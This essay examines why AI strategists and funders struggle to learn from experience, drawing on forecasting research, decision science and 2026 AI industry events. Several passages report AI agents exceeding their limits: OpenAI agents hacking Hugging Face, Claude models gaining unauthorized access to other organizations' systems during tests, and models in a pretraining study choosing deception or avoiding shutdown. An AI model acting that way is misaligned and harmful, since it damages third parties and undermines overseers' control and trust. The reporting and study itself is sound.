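Some strategists have revised their views after noticing a change. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) responded to a METR investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Taking METR's findings at face value, Davidson concluded that AI was accelerating AI research much more than expected and that full automation of this research was closer.

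Hogarth and colleagues say that case D can occur when a person is unaware of the change, so a strategist who knows about it can give the older years less weight. Case D is also an imperfect fit because it requires T to lie entirely inside L. The manager in case D has seen low scorers before, but faster AI development may bring events that nobody has seen, which would make it case C again.

It is also uncertain whether the population has changed for good. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers another explanation for the jump in OpenAI's data. On this account, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited from two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the fast pace may not last, and a strategist would be wrong to discard everything learned in the slower years.

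Outsiders have trouble deciding between such explanations because they see only some of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

### Warnings that change the outcome

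AI researchers publish forecasts and warnings about AI, and developers train models on large amounts of internet text, including discussions of how AI systems might misbehave. If models learn to misbehave from this text, the warnings could help cause the misbehavior they describe. A researcher who then tested the models would find the warnings confirmed, much as the typhoid physician did. This would be an example of case E.

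Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training small language models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. They drew the test questions from articles and textbooks, and wrote extra training documents that matched only the article questions. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text for two of the models:

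| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Writing about AI clearly affected how these models behaved, but the evidence that warnings in particular do harm is weaker. Removing discussion of AI made the models safer, but the filter removed general discussion as well as negative portrayals. Adding documents about misaligned AI increased misaligned choices only on questions that matched those documents. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model trained on the extra documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text.

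Warnings can also help prevent what they predict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. The incidents and the speed of AI progress also persuaded some researchers and industry leaders that AI development should slow down soon. If it slows down and no catastrophe follows, observers will struggle to tell whether the warnings were wrong or helped prevent one.

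A forecast of a technical trend can have the same effect. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for AI companies to adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. If companies kept such promises, a forecast that loss would soon reach a dangerous level could keep it from reaching that level.

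Whether these examples belong in case E depends on what the strategist wants to know. A forecaster predicting what will happen can include people's reactions in the forecast, and the typhoid physician's predictions would have stayed accurate as long as he kept touching tongues. The mismatch becomes a problem when someone wants to know what would happen if people acted differently. The physician's accurate predictions would have misled a hospital deciding whether to stop the examinations.

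### Can steady trends make the environment kind?

Hogarth and colleagues think that kindness and wickedness vary by degree, but their scheme only classifies environments and offers no way to measure how kind or wicked they are. The categories also overlap, since case E includes situations that combine the missing cases of C with the changed population of D. AI strategy as a whole therefore probably belongs in case E, but a funder can't tell from that label how much to discount a particular adviser's experience.

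They also say little about environments that change over time. They expect such environments to be wicked, probably examples of case E, unless people can infer the pattern of change from L. People learn the cycle of the seasons this way, so farmers can know when to plant.

Steady trends in AI capability might qualify for the same exception. Evaluators already rely on them when tests can't measure a model's full abilities. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. The results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and METR used background information about trends to judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

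But the trends have changed pace, and people disagree about why. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), another LessWrong thread with recent additions, discusses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best models' scores rose at a roughly constant pace until 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length, and then at a roughly constant pace about twice as fast. Anthropic's models had a similar speedup in late 2025.

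Many observers attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the benefits of reasoning training later than OpenAI did. If AI agents are the cause, better agents could speed up progress again. If nostalgebraist is right, each company may have had a single speedup followed by another steady period. The same data therefore support very different forecasts, and AI researchers have had only a few of these breaks to learn from.

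The measurements are also becoming less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Pretraining loss avoids some problems with benchmarks, and Kaplan notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

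The exception therefore probably applies to short-term forecasts of capability between breaks. It is much less likely to apply to strategy judgments, even if the trends stay steady. A strategist could correctly predict next year's benchmark scores and still not know how governments will respond to models that capable, or whether a safety method that works now will work on those models.

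## How poor feedback misleads strategists

Even if experience with today's AI systems were a good guide to later ones, strategists would have trouble learning from it. The feedback they get is sparse, incomplete, ambiguous and late, and each of these defects can lead them to false conclusions.

### Few decisions

A strategist who has made several good calls may be skilled or lucky. Suppose one strategist chooses the better option 60 percent of the time and another does no better than a coin toss. Over ten decisions, the coin-tosser has a 17 percent chance of being right at least seven times. The skilled strategist has a 37 percent chance of being right at most five times. A funder that hired whichever had the better record would hire the coin-tosser about a quarter of the time.

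A standard formula gives the number of independent decisions it takes to tell two such people apart. Assume a test that the coin-tosser has only a 5 percent chance of passing (a one-sided 5 percent test) and that the skilled strategist has an 80 percent chance of passing (80 percent power). The number of decisions is then:

*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

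Here *p*₀ is the coin-tosser's success rate and *p*₁ is the skilled strategist's. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent chances. With success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the top line is (0.822 + 0.412)², or about 1.52, and the bottom line is 0.01, so the answer is about 150 decisions. Greater skill takes less time to detect:

| Skilled strategist's success rate | Decisions needed to tell them from a coin-tosser |
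|---|---|
| 80% | 15 |
| 70% | 37 |
| 60% | 153 |
| 55% | 617 |

Few people make 150 large strategic decisions in a career. Someone who made five a year, such as whether to open a new grant program or back a bill, would need 30 years. Someone who made one a year for 30 years would have to be right at least 20 times to pass the test. A strategist with a true success rate of 60 percent would have only a 29 percent chance of passing.

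Large funders make many more grants than this, but the grants aren't independent. If a funder supports 300 projects because it believes that scientists can learn to understand neural networks, many of those projects will succeed or fail together. With an average correlation of ρ between outcomes, *n* decisions carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, the 300 grants carry about as much information as 10 independent decisions, and adding more grants with the same average correlation would never raise the total above 10.

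*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) argues that organizations can still learn from rare events. They can study a single event in more detail, including how it unfolded and several ways to interpret it. They can also learn from events that nearly happened, as when an airline with no crashes studies its near misses, or imagine how history could have gone differently.

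A single case can also refute a sweeping belief. When California passed SB 53, it disproved the belief that no US state would regulate the most advanced AI systems. But many observations of one event are less informative than observations of many separate events. A close study of SB 53 could explain how supporters got the law passed, but it wouldn't show whether the same approach would usually work. March and colleagues accept that the methods they describe don't guarantee valid knowledge.

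### Missing outcomes

*Confidence in Judgment: Persistence of the Illusion of Validity*, a 1978 paper by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, explains why people can remain confident in poor judgment despite feedback. In their model, a judge accepts some candidates, rejects the rest, and later finds out how the accepted ones performed. The accepted candidates' success rate depends on the judge's accuracy, but also on how many candidates would have succeeded anyway and on whether being accepted helped them, so it can be high even if the judge cannot tell good candidates from bad ones.

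Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals for AI safety projects and picks 20 at random, though its staff believe they are choosing carefully. Each project has a 30 percent chance of success without a grant and a 70 percent chance with one. On average, the funder will see 14 successes and 6 failures. The staff will probably conclude that they are good at spotting promising projects.

They never learn that 24 of the 80 rejected projects also succeeded. If they did, they might become even more confident, because 70 percent of the projects they chose succeeded and only 30 percent of the ones they rejected did, even though the money caused the whole difference.

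A second funder could see exactly the same results for the opposite reason. Its staff really can identify strong projects, but other donors would have paid for every project it supports, so its grants change nothing:

| | Funder A chooses at random, and its grants help | Funder B chooses well, and its grants change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Funded projects that succeed | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Rejected projects that succeed | 24 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
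| Funded projects that would have succeeded without the grant | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Successes caused by the grants | 8 | 0 |

Both funders normally see only the first row. This is case C in Hogarth's later framework because the results of rejected projects are missing, and it is also case E because the money has an effect. Only Funder A is making a difference, yet its staff would do no better than chance in a contest to predict which projects will succeed, while Funder B's staff would do well.

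*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a 2026 post co-written by Luc Brinkman, who runs Lens Academy, describes the problem of "hidden failure". An AI safety project can attract users, citations and funding and still have no effect on the risk, or increase it. People can easily see whether others are adopting their work, so they may treat adoption as proof that it is useful.

Funders also lose information when they stop doing things that went badly. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. People who repeat what worked and avoid what failed tend to reject risky options, even when those options are better on average.

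A hypothetical funder is choosing between technical grants and policy grants. Technical grants succeed 90 percent of the time and produce 1 unit of benefit when they do, so they average 0.9 units. Policy grants succeed only 40 percent of the time but produce 5 units when they do, so they average 2 units. If the funder gives up on policy grants when the first one fails, it has a 60 percent chance of abandoning the better option. If it gives up only when the first two both fail, the chance falls to 36 percent.

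The funder will correct some of its errors but not others. If its first policy grant succeeds and makes policy work look better than it is, the funder will make more of these grants and learn that it was too optimistic. If the first grant fails and makes policy work look worse than it is, the funder will stop and never learn that it was too pessimistic. Denrell and March point out that people also do new activities badly at first and may quit before they improve. The funder can avoid some of these mistakes by watching other funders that carried on, but there may be few of them in AI safety.

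### Judging decisions by their results

People tend to judge a decision by its result, even though good decisions sometimes turn out badly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested this tendency in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. In some versions of the case the operation succeeded, and in others the man died.

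The participants knew everything relevant that the physician had known, but they rated the decision better when the patient lived. In further studies, participants thought decision makers were more competent when the outcome was good, and were more willing to let them decide on their behalf. Participants who were asked said that the outcome shouldn't affect their ratings.

Outsiders judging AI companies usually know much less than the people who made the decisions. An accident can be evidence of carelessness because it reveals something about the company's practices that outsiders couldn't see. The absence of an accident is weaker evidence of care if accidents are rare even at careless companies. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) discusses an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.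 Benton considers it partly a matter of luck that Anthropic has had no incident as severe. Ranking the two companies' safety strategies by their worst accident so far could therefore reflect luck rather than the quality of the strategies.

Successful predictions can mislead people even more. Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Good forecasters know that their information is unreliable, so they rarely make extreme predictions. People who overreact to weak evidence make them often and are sometimes right. Denrell and Fang derived this result from a mathematical model and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in economists' forecasts for the *Wall Street Journal*.

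For example, suppose AI progress jumps in one year out of ten, and 100 strategists predict each year whether it will. Eighty are careful and predict a jump in 10 percent of the years when one happens and 1 percent of the years when none does. The other 20 are reckless and predict a jump in half of all years, whatever the evidence. When a jump comes, on average 8 careful strategists and 10 reckless ones will have predicted it. The reckless ones are a fifth of the group but more than half of those who predicted the jump. Over many years, however, the careful strategists are right 90 percent of the time and the reckless ones 50 percent.

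A donor who looked for advisers among the people who foresaw the jump would therefore find mostly reckless ones. The donor could avoid this mistake by checking all of each person's predictions. Denrell and Fang's result doesn't mean that everyone who predicted something surprising has bad judgment. Someone who expected fast AI progress because they had studied steady trends that others ignored may have used better evidence.

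### Results with more than one explanation

A good outcome may have several possible causes, each with a different lesson for strategy. In METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment.

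People can't tell from a year without a catastrophe why none occurred. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the models are too weak to do serious harm, that they are well aligned, or that safeguards are stopping them. If each explanation makes a safe year 99 percent likely, the observer should still consider all three equally likely after such a year. Yet the explanations lead to very different expectations about a much more capable model. If weakness was the reason, the risk will rise as models improve, and it would be a mistake to conclude that existing safety methods had been shown to work.

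METR had made a similar judgment in 2025 about Claude Opus 4. It thought the model could in theory be doing significant misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, but considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. A strategist might count the reviews of 2025 and 2026 as two successes for Anthropic's approach to safety. But the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk had risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

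Better measurement would help people choose between the explanations, but Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to do well on the tests.

Failures can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

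Anthropic has described such incidents in two ways. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a critic's complaint that the company retreated from a letter it had sent to Congress. According to the critic, Anthropic had told Congress that the misconfiguration was the best explanation and that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

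If the misconfiguration was the whole problem, a company should spend more on checking its test environments. If the models' willingness to do harm was also a problem, those checks would only hide that willingness until the models got internet access some other way. March and colleagues noticed the same difficulty in aviation. When a pilot avoids a collision, that is evidence both that flying is dangerous and that pilots can handle the danger.

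### Should people worried about AI risk build frontier models?

The founders of Anthropic were worried about AI risk and decided in 2021 to build frontier models themselves. The company has had years of visible results, but people still disagree about whether it has made things better or worse overall.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the decision in October 2026 in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces. His strategy is a "race to the top," in which Anthropic shows that a company can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the whole industry. As evidence, Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made for safety in the past year, including supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, adding strict safeguards against biological weapons, and delaying the release of its Mythos model. He conceded some mistakes but said he was proud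 of the overall record.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November 2026 to argue the opposite. The signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first." They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company." As Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports, the center made three charges:

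- Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it.
- In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, by dropping commitments to pause on its own if necessary.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included both AI safety researchers and people who want companies to build AI as fast as possible, so the signers can't all share one view of what Anthropic should have done instead. Someone could sign the statement and still believe that the world would be worse off if Anthropic had never existed, since an unsafe company can still be safer than its rivals. Mowshowitz makes a similar point, that a company can be the best available option and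 still not be good enough.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index supports that view. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic ranked first among nine companies in 2026 but received only a C+. Two of the institute's leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, signed the statement against it.

If there is a race to the top, rivals should be copying Anthropic's better practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI had overtaken the other companies in risk assessment by using a broader set of tests and working more with outside testers. OpenAI might have been responding to Anthropic, or it might have done this anyway because its models were becoming more dangerous. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic's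 presence at the frontier did not stop standards from falling on that issue, though they might have fallen faster without it.

Critics have their own explanation of how the company could do harm. Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. Jacob Coxon, another researcher, worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). If they are right, adding a strong competitor makes the problem worse, even if its founders mean well. Dropping the commitments to pause fits this explanation, but it also fits Amodei's, since he defends the change as necessary for flexibility and believes the company has more influence at the frontier.

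Amodei says he has repeatedly learned from experience that a race to the top works much better if the company running it is at the frontier. He has evidence that outsiders lack, such as private conversations with rivals and officials. But he can't observe what they would have done if Anthropic had stayed smaller. AI was becoming more important while Anthropic grew, so officials would probably have paid more attention to safety-minded researchers anyway. Anthropic's success makes the lesson look convincing to its employees and also gives them a reason to want it to be true.

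To settle the dispute, people would need to estimate how much Anthropic sped up AI development, how much it changed the behavior of its rivals and of governments, and what its researchers would have done elsewhere. They would then have to decide how much acceleration to accept in return for better safety practices. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public. Amodei's supporters could see the money as giving a careful company more influence, and the critics as speeding up the AI race.

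### Late answers

A strategist with a mistaken rule can apply it many times before seeing any results. If a funder makes 20 grants a year and must wait five years to learn whether each one worked, it will make 100 grants before the first results arrive. If it needs 150 independent results to detect the mistake, it will wait twelve and a half years and make 250 grants in the meantime.

The funder will feel informed while it waits, because grantees will publish papers and hire staff, colleagues will praise the program, and its original forecasts will go unchallenged for years. March and colleagues note that organizations tend to be too optimistic about the decisions they make. This optimism comes immediately and the results come late, so the short-run lesson is more encouraging than the long-run one. By the time the results arrive, the staff who chose the early grants may have left, and AI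 may have changed so much that the lesson no longer applies.

Even simple technical errors can go unnoticed for months. According to a blog post on the August risk report, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real computer system in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the relevant ones, which staff found while preparing material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. According to the same post, Anthropic had also overlooked, for eleven months, a gap in its classifiers that screen for dangerous chemical and biological content.

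In both cases, the company's records contained a definite answer, and somebody eventually checked them. During those months, anyone at Anthropic who believed that the safeguards were working would have seen no evidence to the contrary. Strategic errors can last longer because no record contains the answer. In 2023, when Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, people had to judge whether a company under competitive pressure would keep a voluntary promise to pause. Some of them may have used that judgment to choose where to work or what laws to support. They didn't learn until February 2026 that Anthropic would drop the commitment, and they still don't know whether stronger laws in 2023 would have worked better.

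### Strategists' doubts about their own work

Some experienced strategists doubt that their own work does more good than harm. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* opens with the claim that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks there is a 49 percent chance that his actions are making things worse. A footnote gives his original, less precise remark from the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said he tended to think that people who go into AI hoping to have a very large effect had odds of doing good that were "worse than 51/49." He expected the odds to get closer to just above 50 percent as these people learned more about all the relevant considerations.

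Karnofsky applied this doubt to himself, saying he had to live with the possibility that his ultimate impact would be negative. But he also called AI safety a great cause and said he was excited to work on it. He thought odds of 60 to 40 were more reasonable for people with narrower aims.

Work can be worth doing even when it is only slightly more likely to help than to harm. If the possible benefit and the possible harm are the same size, *V*, the expected value at Karnofsky's odds of 51 to 49 is 0.51*V* − 0.49*V*, or 0.02*V*. At 60 to 40 it is 0.2*V*. A project with Karnofsky's odds would therefore need stakes more than ten times as large to be a better choice than one with 60 to 40 odds. Someone who believes that AI could determine the future of humanity may well think the stakes are that large.

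But a strategist could hardly ever confirm such a small advantage from experience. If 51 percent of a strategist's decisions helped and 49 percent did harm, the test described earlier would need about 15,500 independent decisions to distinguish that strategist from someone tossing a coin. Karnofsky's belief that the odds are slightly better than even has to rest on arguments about how AI safety work affects the world, because no one could have learned it from results.

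Researchers who try to align current AI models face the same doubt. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) summarizes the dispute. Critics say that this research speeds companies up, because they can't release models without aligning them, and that its methods probably won't work on much smarter systems. They also say it may prevent a small disaster that would have persuaded people to stop. Supporters say that researchers are learning things that may help with smarter systems, or will at least let people safely use somewhat more advanced AI to do further alignment research.

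Halberstadt thinks this dispute shouldn't stop people from taking alignment jobs at the leading companies, because if they refuse, equally talented engineers who don't care about catastrophic risk will take the jobs and the companies won't slow down. If so, a new employee can do only limited good or harm, since the replacement would have done most of the same work. The remaining benefit comes from what someone worried about catastrophe would do differently, such as choosing research that might apply to much smarter systems or resigning publicly over a broken promise. A person who takes the job will see what they achieve there, but not what the other engineer would have done.

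## What a forecasting track record shows

Since the results of past strategic decisions reveal so little, a donor might judge a strategist by a forecasting track record instead. The argument for trusting such a record has four steps:

1. A good forecasting record reflects skill and not luck.
2. The skill holds on questions about AI.
3. Judging strategies draws mainly on that skill.
4. So a good record certifies a person's strategy judgment.

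Certifying someone's judgment means giving sufficient reason to trust it. A forecasting record that falls short of this can still add some evidence about a person or help a donor screen out unreliable people.

Suppose 20 percent of the people applying to advise a funder are good strategists. Among the good strategists, 60 percent have strong forecasting records and 5 percent have very poor ones. Among the other applicants, 30 percent have strong records and 40 percent have very poor ones. A strong record then raises the chance that an applicant is a good strategist from 20 percent to 33 percent, so two out of three applicants with strong records are still not good strategists. A very poor record lowers the chance to 3 percent, so the funder could reasonably turn those applicants away.

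A record has none of these uses if it comes from luck. Psychologists have tested for luck in two large studies of political forecasting.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock began asking economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts to predict events, and in 2005 he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment*. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports 284 experts and more than 82,000 predictions, while Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, count about 28,000. The larger number is probably a count of individual probabilities, since the experts rated three possible outcomes per question, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or strengthening it at the next election. Most questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead.

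The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same chance, a strategy Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Simple rules that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and statistical models did better still. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them, and that years of experience made no difference. The experts did clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

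The test was hard. Collins cites the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that every question offered only plausible answers, so the experts got no credit for ruling out absurd ones. Tetlock and colleagues later wrote that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combined many ideas and doubted themselves. The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes did better and sometimes beat simple forecasting rules. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that experts whom officials and journalists consulted more often tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33.

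### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA's tournament gave researchers a better way to separate skill from luck, because they could identify the best forecasters and then see how they did on new questions. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that the tournament recruited more than 25,000 forecasters. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions in four years, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

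Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied individual skill during the first two years among 743 volunteers who took part in both and made at least 30 predictions. IARPA chose the 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and people could update their forecasts until the question closed.

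The volunteers averaged 0.30 on the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2. Someone who gave every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53. The volunteers' forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent on three days out of four.

The researchers also compared the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had tried about 15 questions each. The better group stayed ahead for the rest of the two years, by an average of about half a standard deviation per question. If scores followed a bell curve, a member of that group would beat a member of the other on roughly 65 percent of questions, so the difference in skill was real but too small to detect in a handful of forecasts.

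### Do top forecasters stay on top?

According to AI Impacts, which takes its figures from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, about 70 percent of the project's superforecasters, the top 2 percent of its participants, kept their status the following year. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2 percent would have.

But the 70 percent figure partly reflects teamwork. Superforecasters spent the next year working with other excellent forecasters, and across the whole project, teams were 23 percent more accurate than individuals. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created."

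Forecasters who worked alone provide a cleaner test. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe an analysis of 515 of them that randomly split each person's questions into two sets, averaging about 21 questions each. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.75, so most of the variation between people was not luck.

The same result gives a rough idea of how long a record needs to be. If *r* is the average correlation between a person's scores on two single questions, the correlation between their average scores on two sets of *n* questions is:

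correlation = *nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

A correlation of 0.75 with about 21 questions implies that *r* is about 0.12. Records of other lengths would then have these correlations with an equally long set of new questions:

| Questions in the record | Correlation with new questions |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.93 |

These figures assume that the new questions are of the same kind and come from the same period. Skill seems to carry over less well from one year to the next. AI Impacts gives a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, again from Tetlock's book. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between people's rankings in successive seasons. Among people who traded in the project's prediction markets instead of stating probabilities, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18.

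A donor should therefore expect a top forecaster to do worse the next year. Someone who scored two standard deviations better than average should score about 1.3 standard deviations better the next year if the year-to-year correlation is 0.65, and 0.8 if it is 0.4. AI Impacts suggests some of the decline may be unrelated to ability, because volunteers have children, change jobs or stop reading the news.

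### Skill and effort

Mellers and colleagues measured how strongly various traits and habits were associated with accuracy:

| Trait or habit | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Spending longer on each question | 0.30 |
| Score on a test of abstract reasoning | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
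| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

The project assigned people to teams and training at random, so it could show that both improved accuracy. The training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent. The correlation between reasoning test scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice helped people with lower scores catch up.

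Frequent updating helped largely because of how the tournament kept score. The researchers averaged a person's score over all the days they had a forecast, so someone who read the news every morning could gain by moving toward the right answer before others did. When they scored only the first forecast on each question, the benefit of updating disappeared, though the other associations remained strong. A superforecaster told AI Impacts that he spent perhaps 15 minutes a day making predictions, but several hours reading news and listening to podcasts.

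A forecasting record measures effort as well as judgment. A busy strategist may have a mediocre record because they never updated their forecasts, which weakens the case for using records to screen people out. A strong record may also depend on hours of attention that the same person wouldn't give to a strategic decision. Comparing only people's first forecasts on each question removes much of this problem, and those forecasts still reflect skill. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis, people's first-forecast scores on one set of questions correlated at 0.68 with their first-forecast scores on another.

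### Short and long horizons

In 2009, two years before the tournament began, Kahneman and Klein put the validity of long-term political forecasting close to zero. The tournament shows that political forecasting a few months ahead has much higher validity, because some forecasters could not have stayed ahead of others for two years if there had been nothing to learn. Mellers and colleagues explain the result with Kahneman and Klein's conditions, saying that the events were regular enough and that the forecasters got plenty of practice, with new Brier scores every time a question closed.

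This is consistent with what Kahneman and Klein said about long horizons. In Tetlock's earlier study, accuracy fell toward chance at about five years. But the two studies differed in other ways too. The experts in the earlier study answered a survey with little at stake, while the tournament's volunteers had training, teams and public rankings. Nobody knows how well superforecasters would have done on the older questions.

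In 2015 Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious points and lucky hits. Later work by Tetlock and colleagues found some accuracy as far as 25 years ahead in forecasts about nuclear powers and borders, which were chosen because they change slowly. They also report that accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had given no short-run advantage. Accuracy therefore depends on the subject as well as the number of years.

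Good short-range forecasters also tend to be better at long-range forecasting. Among Tetlock's experts, calibration on short-range questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on long-range ones. The correlation was 0.44 for discrimination, the ability to tell apart events that will and won't happen. A short-range record is therefore some evidence about long-range judgment. But if everyone's long-range forecasts are close to chance, even the best forecaster may not be accurate enough to rely on.

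Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, raises the possibility that short-range practice teaches habits that harm long-range forecasts. Forecasters may learn that things usually change more slowly than people expect, a rule that works well for questions about the next three months but could fail over ten years. In Hogarth's terms, the learning setting would differ systematically from the target setting. The most practiced forecasters might also trust the rule most.

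### When the wrong forecast has the better record

Sempere uses a catastrophe with a 2 percent chance of happening each year to illustrate the danger of predicting no change. One forecaster knows the risk and always says 2 percent, while another always says 0 percent. The Brier score rewards honesty on average, so the first forecaster has the better expected score. But in every year without a catastrophe, the second scores a perfect 0 and the first scores 0.02², or 0.0004.

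The forecaster who says 0 percent will therefore have the better record until the first catastrophe. At a 2 percent annual risk, the chance of 30 years without one is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent. So a donor who compared the two records after 30 years would, more often than not, prefer the forecaster who was wrong about the risk.

Some forecasting contests use a logarithmic score instead. One version takes the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened and reverses the sign, so that lower is better. The two forecasters' average scores over 30 years would be:

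| Score and outcome | Always says 0% | Always says 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no catastrophe | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Brier score, one catastrophe | 0.0333 | 0.0324 |
| Logarithmic score, no catastrophe | 0 | 0.020 |
| Logarithmic score, one catastrophe | Infinite | 0.150 |

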